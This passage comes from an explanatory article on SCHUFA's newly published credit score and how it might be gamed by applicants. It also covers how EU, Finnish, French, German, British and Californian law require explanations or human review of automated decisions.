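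Others understood the criteria but thought them irrelevant. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" asked a man in Hesse. SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. Both can be right, since a fact can predict missed payments on average but have nothing to do with this man's ability to pay. A 22-year-old objected that the score treats ordinary parts of being young as risks. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, SCHUFA told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or better, and a consumer advice centre considers the complaint only partly justified.

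People also had trouble getting answers. Some asked specific questions about their scores and got general descriptions of the method. One man wrote in early April to request information and a correction, and had heard nothing by 3 May. Another disputed the date from which SCHUFA counted his time at his address, a criterion worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and didn't tell him where the date had come from. Unlike Rodríguez with question 19, he could see exactly how the date affected his score, but he still struggled to get it changed.

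### Does a published rule invite gaming?

A common argument for keeping scores secret is that people who know the rule will game it. Researchers use the term strategic classification for decisions in which people can change their data in response to the rule. The effect on accuracy depends on who changes their data and whether their risk changes too.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. Of the 200 who have recently applied for many accounts, 120 (60%) would default. Of the other 800, 40 (5%) would. The lender refuses the 200 and approves the rest. It then publishes this rule, and 80 of the 200 change their behaviour so that they pass. Here are three possible results:

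| What happens | Approved | Approved but default | Refused but would have repaid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is secret | 800 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 80 typical members of the group hide their applications, and their risk stays at 60% | 880 | 88 | 48 | 136 |
| 80 typical members take on less debt, and their risk falls to 5% | 880 | 44 | 48 | 92 |
| The 80 are mostly bargain hunters, 76 of whom would always have repaid | 880 | 44 | 4 | 48 |

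After publication, the rule gets worse in the first case because applicants have changed only the measured trait. In the second, they have become safer borrowers. In the third, nobody's risk changes, but accuracy improves most because the people who can easily stop applying are the ones who never needed the money. Publication therefore helps a lender when safe borrowers can change more easily than risky ones, or when the change itself makes people safer borrowers.

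Payment history carries the most points in SCHUFA's score, and the straightforward way to keep all 264 is to pay bills on time, which is real improvement. Applications are easier to manipulate. SCHUFA counts all applications for accounts and cards within 28 days as one, and advises people to make theirs close together. This removes an undeserved penalty for people comparing offers, but someone desperate for credit can follow the same advice and look like one of them.

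The three criteria that measure time, together worth up to 244 points, are hard to game because nobody can quickly acquire a 20-year-old bank contract. For the same reason, a newcomer like the nurse can do little about them except wait. They can also reward bad decisions, since her score would keep rising if she turned down a better-paid job in another city to protect her address points, even though this would hurt her finances.

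vzbv reports that some people already feel forced to choose contracts with the score in mind. A man in Bavaria who regularly compares providers complained that he loses points for switching. Opening one new current account costs 35 points for a year if the person has made no other applications. Someone who closes a ten-year-old account could lose up to 49 more if it was their only bank contract and the old one no longer counts. vzbv notes that data-protection rules can prevent SCHUFA from using ended contracts indefinitely, and that the company says it is working on a solution.

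Whether it makes sense to avoid switching accounts depends on how close a person's score is to a threshold. The neighbour could lose 35 points and still be "outstanding", so she would be paying higher bank fees for nothing if she stayed. Someone with 720 points would drop to 685, and from "good" to "acceptable". Companies can also set other cut-offs that aren't in the published table, so a cautious person may give up a cheaper account without knowing whether the points matter.

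The old, secret formula also penalised people for comparing offers. SCHUFA says inquiries made up 40% of the old bank score and make up about 20% of the new one, so people who compared offers before 2026 were probably penalised more and couldn't see it. Publishing the formula gives people a reason to change their behaviour, but it also lets them object to the rule.

The complaints can't show whether gaming has made the score less accurate, and three months is too short to observe many defaults. SCHUFA could test for this by tracking how well each criterion predicts missed payments. If the criteria that people can change easily became less predictive while the time-based ones remained as predictive as before, gaming would be a likely cause. A rise in defaults at every score could reflect a weaker economy.

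### Who hears an exception?

SCHUFA calculates no score for someone who has no bank contract and whom it has known for less than six months. If it has known the person for longer, it gives a score but warns the company that it has little information. If the person has a bank contract, it always gives a score without a warning. Current accounts count as bank contracts, so the lender receives the nurse's 688 without a warning. If she had never opened the account, SCHUFA would have told the lender how little it knew about her.

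This is a limited kind of deferral. SCHUFA passes the uncertainty to the company, but the company may have nobody to consider it, and an automatic system could treat "no score" as a refusal. The warning also depends only on how much data SCHUFA has, so it can't pick out people whose data are plentiful but misleading.

One man who complained had more than €300,000 in available savings and no debts, but a score of 695, only seven points above the nurse's. His score could be correct, because none of the twelve criteria measures savings. They also leave out the nurse's permanent contract, income and credit record abroad. When another man asked SCHUFA to review his score, it told him only that the score was correct and couldn't be changed. If his data were right, that answer was true, but it didn't address whether the scoring rule suited his case.

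vzbv asks how lawmakers can create an effective way to consider hardship and individual circumstances. In vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, it also wants credit bureaus to be people's main point of contact for problems with scores and to employ enough staff to answer them. More staff at SCHUFA would help the man with the disputed address date. They would help the nurse less, because the lender decides whether she gets the loan.

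Jäger says some banks already check applicants' income and spending themselves, so the nurse might be able to show one of them her contract. A phone company or online shop that applies a cut-off automatically may have nobody who would read it. She can add up the twelve numbers to confirm that her score is 688, but she still needs someone with the authority to approve her despite it.

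## What does the law require of each design?

The nurse's right to have someone with that authority hear her case depends on where she lives and who refused her. A few laws restrict the kind of model an organisation may use. Most allow any model but entitle people to an explanation or a human decision. A lender can meet most of these duties with a neural network, but the nurse will often learn less than she would from the tree.

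### Laws that restrict the model

Finland comes closest to requiring readable rules with human escalation, though only for public authorities. Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), the Swedish text of an amendment to the country's Administrative Procedure Act, lets a computer decide a case only if nothing in the case calls for individual judgement or an official has already made the judgements it calls for. The computer must follow "processing rules", which a companion act, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. Both acts took effect on 1 May 2023.

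In an invented example, a woman claims unemployment benefit. If her employer closed the factory, the computer can apply the rule and decide. If she resigned, someone has to judge whether she had a good reason. An official can answer that one question, and the computer can then finish the case.

KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), the decision that introduced such a system for Finland's employment services, describes when cases leave the automatic process. This happens, for example, when a jobseeker's declaration does not match the authorities' records. If a jobseeker comments when given the chance before the decision, the comment also goes to an official. The system uses only rule-based logic, with no learning AI. The transport agency Traficom also does not use learning AI in its automated decisions.

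The definition of processing rules appears to exclude a neural network, because nobody writes its weights. It also fits badly with a tree learned from past cases. The KEHA Centre derives its rules from legislation or from settled practice in applying it, whereas a finding that people with short credit records default more often is only a statistical pattern. An official could copy the learned tree into the rulebook, but each question would still need a basis in law. The reasons for escalation also differ, since the lender escalates cases that reach a leaf with a high error rate, while a Finnish authority escalates questions that legally require judgement.

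The companion act also requires an authority to document its rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. For at least five years after each decision, the authority must be able to show which rules the computer applied and where a person took part. Officials in Arkansas couldn't explain their tree, and the Australian government had no lawful basis for averaging incomes, so both would have struggled to produce these documents.

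However, the Finnish rules cover only administrative decisions, and TemaNord (2024), a Nordic report on digital administration, notes that they don't apply to other digital tools. They therefore wouldn't stop an authority from using a neural network to choose whom to investigate, as the Dutch tax administration did with its model. Data-protection and equality law would still apply.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, because the law included safeguards. The authority must understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled her case. The Council concluded that an algorithm can't be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, or if the authority can't describe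 how it works without revealing a protected secret. The second limit would have ruled out Idaho's "trade secret" budget formula.

An authority could use a neural network within the limit on self-revision if it trained the network once, fixed its weights, and tested and approved each new version. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. The Council didn't decide whether an after-the-fact explanation would be detailed enough, but one that may give the wrong reasons is unlikely to satisfy the duty.

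### Laws that demand an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about them. Two rulings by the EU's highest court clarify who must provide this information and what it must contain.

The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA (case C-634/21). The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive for what another company does, as the law firm Heuking (2026) summarises it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The nurse's score of 688 counts as a decision by SCHUFA if a phone company automatically refuses everyone below 700 points, but probably not if a bank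 officer weighs it against her contract and income. Many real cases fall between these two.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet (case C-203/22). *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused to extend a woman's contract because the bureau's automated check suggested she couldn't afford €10 a month. When she asked about her score, the bureau sent her one that showed excellent creditworthiness and refused to explain further, citing trade secrets. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the bureau should disclose her data, the values it had derived from them and exactly how its model turned those values into a score. He also wanted a list of other people it had scored by the same rules.

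Under the EU court's ruling, the bureau has to give a shorter explanation, in clear and accessible language, of the procedure and principles it actually applied to the woman's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is both concise and easy to understand. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed her score. A company that claims a trade secret still has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

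A lender with a neural network can therefore comply by giving a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the nurse that a two-year credit record would have reversed the refusal. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that a company can choose whichever true explanation makes it look best. If a different nationality would also have reversed the refusal, the lender could hide this discrimination by truthfully mentioning only her credit record. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body with access to the model produce the explanations instead.

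They also criticise the court for denying people the formula, since experts could use it to check a scoring system for those people. The three-question tree avoids this conflict because the complete rule is short enough to serve as the explanation.

Germany now requires more detail. Omlor (2026), in *Problemschwerpunkte des reformierten Verbraucherdarlehensrechts*, reports that the Bundestag passed its consumer credit reform on 17 April 2026 and that the new rules apply from 20 November. The reform adds section 37a, on scoring, to the Federal Data Protection Act. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the legal committee's recommendation from two days before the vote, sets out what a company that calculates a score must disclose on request:

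- the personal data and criteria it used
- the relative weights of the criteria that influence the score most
- how much the score can reliably indicate
- the scores it produced and who received them

The section also bans the use of some data in scores, including a person's name, age, sex, bank transactions and "address data". The committee's text doesn't specify whether address data include how long someone has lived at an address, which SCHUFA uses in its new score.

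The duty to disclose weights is easiest to meet with a points table, which gives each factor a fixed weight. In a neural network, the effect of a long credit record can depend on whether the applicant has missed a payment, so the record has no single weight. A lender could report an average, but it might not be accurate for any applicant. A decision tree has the same problem, because the importance of one answer depends on the others. However, the applicant can at least follow her own path through the tree.

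American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It can't say only that she failed to reach the required score. These requirements apply whether the lender uses human judgment, a decision tree or a neural network to decide.

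The reasons in the notice must be factors the lender actually used, but the lender need not explain how much each one counted or what would have changed the result. "Short credit history" could be enough for the nurse. The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way of choosing the reasons, such as comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average. A lender could use SHAP scores in a similar way for a network, listing only the facts that raised her predicted risk. But the choice of method can change which reasons appear in the notice.

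### Laws that demand a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply where automation is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, as Finland's 2023 acts do. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

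A tree with escalation doesn't by itself satisfy the EU right to human intervention. When the lender's tree refuses an applicant for a missed payment, the decision is fully automated, so the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, however high the tree's confidence was. The lender therefore also needs a way for applicants to request an officer themselves. A lender with a neural network needs the same and can build it just as easily.

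Several newer laws give people similar rights. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the safeguards in Britain's version of the GDPR. Germany's new rules on credit checks appear alongside section 37a in its official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers automated decisions at work (GovBuddy, 2026).

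| Law | When it applies | What the person gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to respond and contest | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The same, plus information about the decision | 5 February 2026 |
| German data protection act, section 37a | Decisions based on a score | A decision by a person and a chance to respond and contest | 20 November 2026 |
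| German data protection act, section 30 | Consumer credit checks that include automated processing | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review of the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| California, SB 947 | Dismissal or discipline based primarily on a system's output | Human corroboration, a written notice and, on request, a description of the data used | 1 July 2027 |

Section 37a could help the nurse if a phone company refuses her because of her 688 points. She now has the right to ask for a person to decide and to show that person her contract. But the committee's text sets no standard for when the person should depart from the score, so she has no assurance that the contract will count.

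Finland also bars authorities from automating their review of automated decisions, and the review must be free. In France, an authority that hears an appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone.

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to prepare for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A neural network can meet these requirements, because overseers must be able to interpret its output but don't have to follow every calculation. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers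 agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and benefits.

The AI Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules people have written. These duties therefore probably wouldn't apply to a hand-written tree, but they probably would apply to a tree built from past cases. They also wouldn't have applied to Robodebt's averaging of incomes.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement?

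An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the computer produces. Under guidelines that EU data-protection regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the model's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as fully automated. The British test is similar, but also requires considering how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

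The officer who receives the nurse's file from the tree should pass this test easily, because she isn't given a recommendation to sign off on and can ask for documents and reach her own conclusion. The same is true if a neural network escalates the file and the lender hides the score from her. Readability makes little difference to the test, because even an officer who can't trace how a network weighed the nurse's data before refusing her can assess the data and the contract herself.

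Cases are harder when the model recommends a decision and an officer signs it. Neither the guidelines nor the British law sets a minimum time per file or a minimum share of overrides. An officer who signs 300 recommended refusals in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each, too little time to call an employer. If she agrees with 99% of the recommendations, the model may be excellent, or she may not be reading the files. A lender could find out which by recording the documents she opens and by including test files with known errors.

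Formal authority isn't enough to pass the EU test either. The Idaho officials who believed they had no authority to question the budget formula would probably fail it. An insurer's reviewers would probably fail it too if managers really required them to stay within 1% of a predicted length of stay.

### When a machine recommends and an official signs

Articles 22 and 22C do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved in a decision, even if the model strongly influenced the result. Someone refused by an official who followed a computer's advice may therefore lack the right to human review that they would have had if the computer alone had refused them. Given the evidence on automation bias, they may need a review just as much.

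The SCHUFA ruling closes part of this gap. Under the ruling, the score itself is an automated decision if it is decisive and the officer merely signs off on the result. The ruling helps less when the officer gives the score some weight but also considers other facts.

Germany's section 30 goes further because it applies whenever a consumer credit check includes automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender to explain the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, and to review the result. The nurse could challenge a refusal by the officer as well as one by the tree. The lender must tell her about these rights without being asked. The section implements an EU directive that generally bars member states from offering more or less protection, so borrowers elsewhere in the EU should have similar rights. This right to review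 covers ordinary consumer credit, not mortgages or decisions about benefits.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision, including those a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A lender with a neural network could meet this duty by describing how the score affected the decision and what else the officer considered. It's unclear whether people can already use this right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is outside the chapter whose main duties lawmakers postponed, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

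California's SB 947 bars employers from dismissing or disciplining a worker solely because of an automated system's output. An employer that relies "primarily" on the output must have a person corroborate it. If the person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States.

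The reviewer may corroborate the output with outside evidence, such as witness interviews, or with only the data that produced it. Relying on that data alone is a weak check, because the reviewer may repeat the model's mistake. An employer can comply while using an opaque network, because the worker can ask for a description of her data but not for an explanation of how the system used it. The law also covers systems derived from statistical modelling, so a learned decision tree is covered even though it is readable.

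The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers may claim that a manager's opinion mattered more than the score. But once a worker shows in a legal case that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. A union agreement can waive the law if it offers its own protection from algorithmic management.

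Huq argues that an older duty can fill the gap for public authorities in Britain. They have to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. This duty comes from the 1976 *Tameside* case. The education secretary had ordered a council to abandon its plan to keep selective grammar schools, because he doubted that it could choose the pupils in time. The House of Lords ruled against him, and Lord Diplock found that he hadn't properly informed himself about whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers' help.

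Huq would extend this duty from the facts of the case to the AI system that influenced the decision. An official who relied heavily on a network's risk score would need evidence that the network was suitable and reliable for that purpose. An authority could provide this evidence by testing the network, without making it readable. But under the existing standard, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Huq thinks that standard is flexible enough, while the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that it is and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. The duty binds only public bodies. If an officer at the nurse's bank considers a network's recommendation and then follows it, the nurse can't use *Tameside* to ask whether the bank tested the network on people like her.
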